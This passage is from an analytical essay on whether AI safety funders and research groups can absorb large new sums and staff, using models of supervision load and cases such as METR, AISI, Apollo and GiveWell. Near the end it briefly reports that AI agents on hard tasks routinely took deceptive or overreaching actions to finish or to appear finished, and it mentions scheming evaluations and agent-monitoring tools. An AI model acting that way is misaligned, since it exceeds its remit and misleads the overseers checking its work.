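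Much larger sums may follow from Anthropic, which first sold shares to the public in November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that employees had pledged an estimated $23 billion in stock and that the company's matching gifts would add roughly $53 billion, both at $95 a share. At the closing price on November 23, the two together were worth about $70 billion. The company had also put stock worth about $74 billion into a fund of its own, with no timetable for paying it out. The seven founders' pledge was worth $112 billion at the offering price, but according to the company's filing, it is revocable.

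Little of this can reach a charity soon. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Even then, they may put the shares in donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts with no deadline for paying out. Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety, since nonprofits in global health and animal welfare hope for the money too. If a tenth of the $70 billion went to AI safety over ten years, that would be $700 million a year, about 40 percent of the 2026 total in the table.

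Preparing for money that may not arrive is risky. One commenter recalled that grants from the FTX Future Fund led many people to leave their jobs and start AI safety organizations. A few months later the money disappeared, leaving more people competing for the same amount of funding as before the grants.

### Are grantmakers the bottleneck?

The April review repeats an estimate that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants for a living. In May 2026, a Coefficient Giving staff member wrote that this tiny group had tens of billions of dollars to allocate. A new grantmaker there would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. If Coefficient Giving hired one fewer, that money would usually "just sit in an account for another year".

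The best evidence for this comes from Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team, which tripled its staff in about a year and increased its grants from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025. A grantmaker there thought the impact per dollar had stayed about the same. If good opportunities had been running out, the extra grants should have been worse. But the team was judging its own grants soon after making them, and a research grant may take years to show results.

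The $30 million is also an overestimate of what one more grantmaker adds. If the money would otherwise go out a year later, the hire adds only the value of having it a year sooner. If a year's delay reduced a grant's value by 10 percent, the hire would add $3 million. The figure could be higher if some opportunities disappear in the meantime, and a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker reported seeing proposals that seemed good enough rejected or delayed for lack of staff.

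A commenter on the May post, which was a recruitment notice, asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't simply give more to groups it already knew. The commenter said Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell could each "absorb an extra $10 million" and do some good with it. The commenter also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires people temporarily to study applicants for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars. If this is fairly easy, the commenter argued, Coefficient Giving could do it too, and if it is hard, the fund is doing harm and should stop.

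The staff member declined to discuss the five groups but gave four reasons why a group that Coefficient Giving rates highly might still lack money:

- the group wants money from other funders, which is scarcer
- it could do some good with more money, but not enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard
- it only recently became able to use more, and Coefficient Giving can't recheck every grantee every few months
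- it is waiting in the queue for somebody to look at it

Only the third and fourth are shortages of grantmakers. The second is a disagreement about what absorbing money means. The commenter counted any use with a positive expected benefit, while Coefficient Giving counted only uses above a minimum return, which is the distinction Adler drew in 1965. Even filling all five gaps would have taken only $50 million, or 5 percent of what Coefficient Giving planned to spend on AI that year.

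The staff member had a better reply to the comparison with the other fund. Responding to applications takes relatively little time, but most of the new grantmakers' work would be deciding what the field lacked and finding someone to start it. That work might well take far more hours per dollar, and it is much harder for an outsider to check because the missing organizations don't exist yet.

When asked why the funder didn't hire more young people, the staff member said that it often did, and that several had moved a lot of money within 18 months. But it could take on only so many before it needed more experienced managers. The funder had run into the same limit on people as the groups it funds. Longview had grown from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and the April review speculated that faster growth might lower quality, but stressed that no funder had said so.

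### GiveWell in 2026

GiveWell is a rare test of whether a supposed limit holds when much more money arrives. A GiveWell employee recalled that in early 2026 many people in conversations and group chats assumed it could direct no more than about $500 million to $600 million that year, and concluded that it had no "absorptive capacity" left, meaning capacity for more money.

In July, Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced an increase from $175 million, and GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) forecast that its total grants for the year would approach or exceed $1 billion. The employee took this as proof that the doubters had been badly wrong, because GiveWell had quickly found new opportunities once it expected more money.

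A commenter involved with another global health fund, who admired GiveWell and donated to it, was less sure. GiveWell's grants had stayed at around $400 million a year for several years, apart from a dip in 2023. It had also taken in more than it gave out each year from 2021 to 2023. The commenter would have bet on the same happening in 2026 and expected the final figures for 2025 to show it too, which they did. The figures for 2024 come from GiveWell and those for 2025 from GiveWell (2026), with each year counted from February to January.

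| Year | Money raised | Money directed to programs |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $415 million | $397 million |
| 2025 | $616 million | $427 million |

Donations rose by 49 percent in 2025, but the money GiveWell directed to programs rose by only 8 percent, as one would expect if finding and checking new programs takes time. The pace then picked up. By the middle of 2026, GiveWell had committed over $400 million, nearly as much as in the whole of 2025, even before Coefficient Giving's larger commitment became public.

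It is still unclear whether the total reached $1 billion. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, reports that by November 30 Coefficient Giving had funded 30 of GiveWell's recommended grants that year, worth $373.4 million, or 37 percent of its commitment. GiveWell also directs other donors' money, and large grants may come through in December, so its total could be much higher. In July, GiveWell had only forecast that the old limit would no longer hold. Coefficient Giving had called its increase a one-off surge, and four months later it promised $3.5 billion more for the next two years.

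Even a total of $1 billion wouldn't show that GiveWell's capacity had no limit at that level, because the last grants might do less good than the first. Reid accepts that more money lowers the return on GiveWell's next grant, but expects that GiveWell will still find far more excellent opportunities than it can fund. A fair test would compare the last grants of 2026 with those of 2025, using the same minimum standard. The episode does undermine the habit of inferring a limit from past spending, since an organization that has always directed $400 million may have reached its limit or may never have had a reason to look for more.

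Reid also explains that the money has to come early because grantees must make bigger plans, hire staff and expand into new regions before they can absorb much more of it. So the amount they can absorb depends partly on how many people they have, and a funder can raise it by paying in advance. In September, Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) asked whether there would be enough fundable plans and enough leaders to carry them out. Budiman (2026), in *Request for Proposals*, invited applications from new or growing funds that might each go on to distribute $100 million or more from other donors. The grants on offer ranged from $200,000 to over $50 million.

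AI safety funders would find it hard to spend the way GiveWell does. The 30 grants averaged $12.4 million each, and one paid $62.6 million for campaigns to distribute over 16 million mosquito nets in Nigeria. Coefficient Giving's published AI grants in 2025 averaged about $1.8 million, so giving the same amount took about seven times as many grants. Some AI safety groups receive far more, and Smith reports that Redwood Research got $36 million in November 2025. But a research group usually has to hire people to use more money, whereas a malaria charity can buy more nets for a program that already works.

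## How well each theory fits small, grant-funded AI safety groups

Most of the evidence for these theories comes from organizations that sell something or do fairly predictable work, and many of them are far larger than the typical AI safety group. A nonprofit with a dozen researchers depends on grants and a few senior people, and may be working on questions that nobody knows how to answer. An invented case helps show which theories are still useful for such a group.

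### Doubling a group of 12

The nonprofit has three research leads, senior researchers who set a project's direction and supervise the others working on it. Each lead has three direct reports. A funder offers enough money to hire 12 more people within a year, which would give each lead seven.

The case is plausible. METR's job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff, Research* describes three main research streams and offers $250,000 to $450,000 a year. At those salaries, 12 recruits would cost $3 million to $5.4 million a year in pay alone.

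Penrose's limit depends on how much time experienced people can spare. If current work takes 80 percent of everyone's time, the 12 experienced people have 2.4 person-years left for training. That is enough for all 12 recruits if each needs a fifth of an experienced person's time for a year, but for only six if each needs two-fifths. If only the leads can train people, the group has 0.6 of a person-year for training, enough for one recruit who needs two-fifths.

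The leads' time budget gives a different answer. As in the earlier example, each lead has 12 hours a week for supervision, and supervising an experienced report takes one hour. If a newcomer takes two hours and projects are separate, each lead can add four people. If the work interlocks and every pair of reports takes another 12 minutes of the lead's time, each lead can add only three, which uses all 12 hours, so the group can hire nine people.

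The exception formula is stricter. With the earlier values, a trained researcher who solves 80 percent of problems alone takes 1.6 hours of a lead's week, and a newcomer who solves 30 percent takes 5.6. Each lead has 7.2 hours left after helping three trained people, which is enough for one newcomer. The group can hire three people this year and three more next year. Each lead then has five trained reports and four hours left, too little for another newcomer, so growth stops at 18. Seven trained reports would take only 11.2 of a lead's 12 hours, so three leads could run a trained group of 24, but the group can't reach that size by hiring and training newcomers.

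Doubling from 12 to 24 people also raises the number of pairs from 66 to 276. If each colleague takes up 1 percent of a person's time, total output rises from 10.7 to 18.5 people's worth of work. At 2 percent it rises only from 9.4 to 13, and above about 2.9 percent, doubling reduces output. Splitting into six teams of four avoids most of this but requires six leads. There are then 51 regular links, 36 inside the teams and 15 among the leads, fewer than the 66 before doubling.

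The table shows how many people the group could hire in a year under three sets of assumptions.

| Limit | Routine evaluations | Mixed research | Open-ended research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for training | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Leads' time budget | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| Exceptions | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| Pairs, if everyone works as one team | 38 | 13 | 5 |

In the middle column, training takes two-fifths of a person's time, coaching on interlocking work takes two hours, and each colleague takes 2 percent of a person's time. For routine evaluations, training takes half as much time, projects are separate, and each colleague takes 1 percent. Trained people solve 90 percent of these problems alone, and newcomers solve 70 percent. For open-ended research, training takes twice as much time as in the middle column, coaching takes three hours, each colleague takes 3 percent, and trained people solve half their problems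 alone.

The leads' time runs out first except in routine work, where doubling is just possible. The second and third rows describe the same 12 hours and differ only in how many of them a newcomer needs. Nobody seems to have measured that number in an AI safety group. The 5.6-hour figure is probably too high if experienced colleagues can answer some of a newcomer's questions. If they answer half, each lead can take two newcomers, and the mixed group can hire six.

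So the mixed group could probably grow by a quarter to three-quarters in a year. If the leads halved their research time, even the strict version of the exception formula would allow nine recruits instead of three. But that might not be worth it, since the leads' research may be the reason the funder wanted the group to grow.

Choosing recruits also takes time. METR relies mainly on work tests and usually adds an in-person trial. If each hire takes a month of staff time and three leads split a quarter of that work equally, hiring 12 people would take each lead a month, or about three hours a week over the year.

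### Grants instead of revenue

A firm's profits eventually fall if it hires too many people, but a nonprofit's income depends on what funders think of it, and they may keep paying long after the last few hires have stopped adding anything. A law firm can stop hiring when the next associate would cost more than they bring in. A nonprofit can't apply that test because nobody pays for its research results one by one. For the same reason, a funder can set a minimum return in Adler's sense but can't observe whether the last grant met it.

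Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming (hiding aims that their developers don't share), is a partial exception. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company that can pursue a social purpose alongside profit (Apollo Research, 2026). It cited growing market demand, which it thought a nonprofit would struggle to meet at scale. Investors fund its product team, while philanthropy still funds its governance work and some of its research. Apollo will learn from its sales whether developers want its monitoring tools, but a tool can sell well without doing much to prevent a catastrophe.

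A short grant can also end before a new hire's output makes up for the recruitment, training and pay. In the earlier ramp-up example, this happened in month 23. The next table shows the balance when a grant ends, in months of normal output, if the search for the hire begins on the grant's first day.

| Length of grant | Search takes 6 months | Search takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | −4.4 | −1.0 |
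| 2 years | −1.3 | −3.1 |
| 3 years | 2.3 | 0.5 |

Only the three-year grant lasts long enough. A group with one year of money therefore has good reason to hire only people who need almost no training, which may partly explain the selectivity MATS found in its interviews.

A hire who doesn't contribute enough to make up for the time one group spent training them may still benefit the field. Marius Hobbhahn made this argument in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023), soon after founding Apollo. He proposed a "starter package" that would pay up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 each, including expenses, for about a year. If the group failed, its members could take their skills to another one.

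This is a fair reply if other groups are hiring. But a year is barely longer than the nine months a newcomer needs to reach full output in the ramp-up example, so the package suits people who are already nearly trained. Hobbhahn noted that AI safety groups could hire people who contributed from the first day, which he thought was convenient for the groups but a bad sign for the field.

### When nobody agrees what a good answer is

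The sociologist Richard Whitley's concept of task uncertainty helps describe how research differs from the work in most of these studies. His book *The Intellectual and Social Organization of the Sciences* (1984) compares fields by two kinds of task uncertainty. Technical uncertainty is high when researchers can't rely on their methods to give clear results, and strategic uncertainty is high when they disagree about which problems matter. Where both are high, written procedures don't help much, and people depend on personal contact and on the judgment of whoever leads the work.

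Many people in AI safety call their field preparadigmatic, meaning that its researchers have not agreed on its problems, methods or standards of success. Strategic uncertainty seems high. In one online discussion, a commenter complained that MATS had dropped mentors who worked on real problems in favor of mentors who worked on "useless but easy problems". Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, thinks the field has many promising lines of research that could use more people. A newcomer who trained under one of these two people could learn to reject work that the other admires.

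In the exception formula, this kind of uncertainty lowers the share of problems that people can solve alone and raises the time an expert needs to answer each question. If trained researchers solve half their problems alone, each needs four of a lead's 12 hours, so the lead can supervise three. If each question also takes twice as long, each researcher needs eight hours, so the lead can supervise only one and the group of 12 would already be too big.

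Teams within one organization can differ a lot in how easily they can check their work. *Apollo Update May 2026* describes Apollo Research's shift from testing today's models for scheming toward asking whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default. Researchers can get a test result within weeks, but they can't fully check a prediction about future models until those models exist. Meanwhile, Apollo's monitoring team sells software that watches coding agents, and customers can report when it fails.

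The argument from uncertainty is weakest for this second kind of work, which takes up much of the field's time. Running thousands of evaluations requires people to build and repair the platforms and process the data. Interpretability requires engineers to write software that records and analyzes what happens inside a model, and they can usually tell whether that software works.

In the mixed group, each lead had 7.2 hours for newcomers. That is enough for one open-ended researcher or for three engineers who solve 70 percent of their problems alone, which would make nine engineers across the group. The engineers would help only as long as the leads had enough good experiments for them to run. Still, "preparadigmatic" describes the leads' work better than most of their staff's, and groups can use the label as an excuse for not defining jobs that somebody could define.

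### Growth through new groups

If each group can grow only slowly, the field might still grow quickly by founding more of them. Kidd argued for this in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025). He reported that applications to mentor at MATS were growing by half each year, while the number of working researchers was growing by only a quarter. He wrote the piece with the help of ChatGPT, described it as "a lot of hot takes", and admitted a conflict of interest because he had built up an organization himself.

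Kidd wanted the field to become 10 to 100 times larger in eight years, which would take growth of about 33 to 78 percent a year. At 25 percent a year, it would become only six times larger. He thought founders and training programs were the main constraint. He blamed a culture that gives researchers more status and funders who had sometimes deliberately slowed young groups down.

Hobbhahn had made a similar case two years earlier. He guessed, without a solid method, that there were 2 to 20 times as many capable candidates as places. He answered the objection that mentors were scarce by saying that many fairly junior people would make good mentors, and that many senior people at large laboratories did little mentoring.

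His reply matters because new groups don't automatically create more training capacity. Suppose one of the three leads in the mixed group leaves to found a new organization. The founder has 12 hours a week for supervision and can take two newcomers. The two remaining leads now share nine trained people, so one has four reports and can take one newcomer, while the other has five and can't take any. Together the two organizations can take three recruits, the same as before, and the founder still has to raise money and set up a payroll.

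Founding a group therefore gets around a limit on size, but it relaxes a limit on growth rate only if the founder's ability to supervise was previously unused. A senior researcher who leaves a job with no reports would add places for two newcomers, while a lead who leaves a small nonprofit would add none because they were already supervising people there.

One of Kidd's critics said that if the aim was only a bigger field, people could join Anthropic, Google DeepMind or the nonprofit FAR AI, which "can consume tons of talent", though the critic thought the results at many such places would be quite bad. Kidd doubted that a great founder would do more to scale up research by joining one of them than by starting something new.

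The same commenter thought founders in this field needed better judgment than founders of ordinary start-ups because no market would correct them. The commenter also thought young people told to found an AI safety group might end up selling training environments to the companies they worried about. Kidd knew of only two such start-ups and about 150 organizations that promoted safety. The commenter replied that selling training environments had become very profitable only recently, so it was too early to count. Another critic struggled to think of a successful group without at least one experienced founder, and someone asked whether Apollo had had one.

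The sharpest dispute was about dilution. Kidd thought programs could keep standards high by being selective. MATS's acceptance rate fell from 33 percent in summer 2022 to 4.3 percent in summer 2025, and he reported that mentors' ratings and coding scores had risen. The commenter thought the typical participant had got worse, and claimed that half of participants could hardly explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. Kidd rejected that claim.

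Both views could be partly right. Coding scores measure skill, but the critic was mostly worried about purpose, which neither side had a way to measure. A low acceptance rate doesn't settle the question either, because a prestigious program attracts people who want the prestige. One person who helped at recruiting workshops from 2018 to 2020 recalled that the workshops' clearest effect on any participant was to send them to OpenAI to make models more capable.

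Another commenter argued that when a field grows slowly enough, newcomers have time to absorb its ideas and pass them on. This is Penrose's argument applied to a whole field. If nobody leaves, a fifth of the people in a field that grows by 25 percent a year have been there for less than a year, compared with half in a field that doubles every year.

Grantmakers also have to assess each new group, and at the rates Hobbhahn proposed, $100 million would pay for between 67 and 200 groups of five. Each group would need a board, accounts and a sensible order of hiring. *What new AI safety orgs get wrong about operations*, by someone with 12 years' experience of young nonprofits in other fields, lists these among the things that go wrong in the first year. Splitting 60 people into 12 groups of five means solving these problems 12 times instead of once.

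### How fast real groups have grown

METR had about 20 people when it posted *Technical Recruiter*, the advertisement for its first recruiter, probably in late 2024. Its staff page now lists 25 technical and seven operations staff, as well as leaders and policy staff. If that date is right, METR has grown by at least 25% a year.

METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, called hiring excellent researchers and engineers the central constraint on its work. She added that fundraising limited recruitment to some degree because AI companies were offering so much money. Her comments come from an appeal for donations, but they suggest that METR may run short of candidates before it runs short of time to train them. Barnes also wanted people who might otherwise work at AI companies because the companies' safety arguments were becoming harder to follow. Understanding such outside knowledge is part of what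 Cohen and Levinthal call absorptive capacity.

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR gave full-time jobs to some of its infrastructure contractors, who already knew its systems, and hired an experienced chief operating officer. Both kinds of hire should reduce the load on existing staff. METR's technical staff also includes Ajeya Cotra, formerly of Open Philanthropy. Hiring someone like her gives METR an experienced person without adding anyone to the AI safety field.

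The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has grown faster. In May 2024, AISI reported having more than 30 researchers on its technical team, and it now has over 100 technical staff. If that took two and a half years, the team grew by about 60 percent a year, though "technical staff" may be a broader category than "researchers". AISI's chief scientist and research director had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. AISI could therefore hire experienced research leads, which the group of 12 may not be able to do.

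Apollo began in 2023 with eight researchers and engineers. In May 2026 it had three people in its new San Francisco office, wanted more than ten there by the end of the year, and was about to open another office in Washington. Most of this expansion was still only planned, but an established group can send experienced people to a new office, as the Japanese manufacturers did.

These records show that groups can grow by 25 to 60 percent a year, but not whether that growth was worthwhile, because headcounts don't measure how much useful research each new person added. The records also cover only groups that kept growing. Redwood Research tried to grow fairly quickly but had decided by 2023 to shrink again. Hobbhahn still considered it mostly a success because it had trained very good researchers.

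### The wartime comparison

People who want much faster growth often point to the Second World War. Hobbhahn noted that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people and the Apollo moon program employed 400,000. He estimated that 100 to 500 people were working on alignment, and wanted their number to grow tenfold every two years, which means more than tripling every year. At 50 percent a year, growing tenfold takes nearly six years.

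*Industrializing a small field* (2026) draws a more useful lesson from the same history. The engineer Vannevar Bush won authority and money from President Roosevelt, then personally recruited a handful of senior academics and research managers, who brought in many of the other scientists. The post proposes that AI safety funders stop waiting for applications and offer money to whole research groups in neighboring fields. Its example is the work of Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, whose framework AI verification researchers had adopted. The post found no sign that a funder had asked the two cryptographers to extend it.

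A research group that joins as a whole brings its own lead, who already knows the members, so it needs much less of the organization's scarce supervision than the same number of individual recruits. Adding such a group resembles growth by takeover in the tests of Penrose's theory.

The comparison is weaker in other ways. Most of the 130,000 people built and ran industrial plants. The physicists had a fairly definite goal and could tell whether they had reached it, whereas alignment researchers don't agree on what would count as success. The physicists' goal became clearer once British scientists had worked out that a bomb would need only kilograms of uranium. A group of cryptographers might also accept the money and carry on much as before, which is the dilution problem again. The precedent is therefore better evidence for recruiting experienced teams to work on well-defined problems, such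 as verification, than for expanding the whole field a thousandfold.

### AI agents and the leads' workload

AI agents would make all of this much easier if they could do what research leads do. So far, they are better at the work that leads supervise. METR's progress report found that when progress is easy to check, agents complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but they are much weaker at strategic judgment.

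METR tested judgment more directly in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) by having models design new evaluations, which is a large part of a lead's job there. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. But METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it.

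In the mixed group, if agents triple the number of problems each researcher handles and researchers still pass one in five to their lead, three researchers need 14.4 hours of the lead's week instead of 4.8. The lead has only 12, so the leads are overloaded before anyone new arrives. If agents also help researchers solve 95 percent of problems without the lead, the three need only 3.6 hours. Checking the agents' output could use up much of the time saved. At 1.6 hours per researcher, it would bring the total to 8.4 hours. The nine researchers would then handle as many problems as 27 did before, so the group might not need to double.

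How much checking agents need therefore matters a great deal. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish, or to appear to have finished. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's benchmark with data on real work inside AI companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark implied that agents could handle tasks 33 times as long as those they managed at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those they managed at Google. At the OpenAI ratio, a group that expected to give an agent a week's work at a time could give it only a little over an hour's worth. Better tools could reduce the checking needed. AISI has released Transect, which helps evaluators follow what an agent did and decide which parts to examine closely.

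*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a 2026 position paper, argues that a lack of institutional capacity limits automated alignment research more than a lack of intelligence does. It criticizes the idea that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months, once AI is capable enough. If the paper is right, groups can't wait until that period begins to hire, because someone who joins on its first day would spend most of it learning the job.

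On the other hand, agents got noticeably better at evaluation design in a single year, while the hire in the ramp-up example took almost two years to make up for the effort spent on training. A group that trains someone for work agents will soon do may never recover that effort. Training people who could become leads is therefore safer, unless agents learn to do that job as well.

### How the theories compare

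The ratings below are judgments of how useful each theory is to a group like the one in the example, not of how well it did in its original tests.

| Theory | Fit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Span of control | Good | A few leads do most of the supervision, and their time usually runs out first. |
| Penrose's theory of firm growth | Good | Newcomers depend on a few experienced people, though a group can sometimes hire leads from outside. |
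| Absorptive capacity for money | Fair | Returns should fall when leads are scarce, but nobody can measure the return on the last grant. |
| Absorptive capacity for knowledge | Fair | Groups need insiders to follow what AI companies are doing, but the theory doesn't predict how many people they can hire. |
| Stage models | Poor | New groups do need better administration as they grow, but no study shows at what size. |
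| Brooks's law | Fair | Small teams avoid most of the pairwise links, but training costs matter a lot when a grant is about to end. |
| Studies of new hires | Good | They explain why short grants discourage training, although the figures come from more routine jobs. |
| Knowledge hierarchies | Good for engineering, fair for open-ended research | They explain why leads become overloaded, but assume that people can recognize a right answer. |
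| Studies of research groups | Fair | The work is similar and the results favor paying for more group heads, but papers are a poor measure of safety research. |
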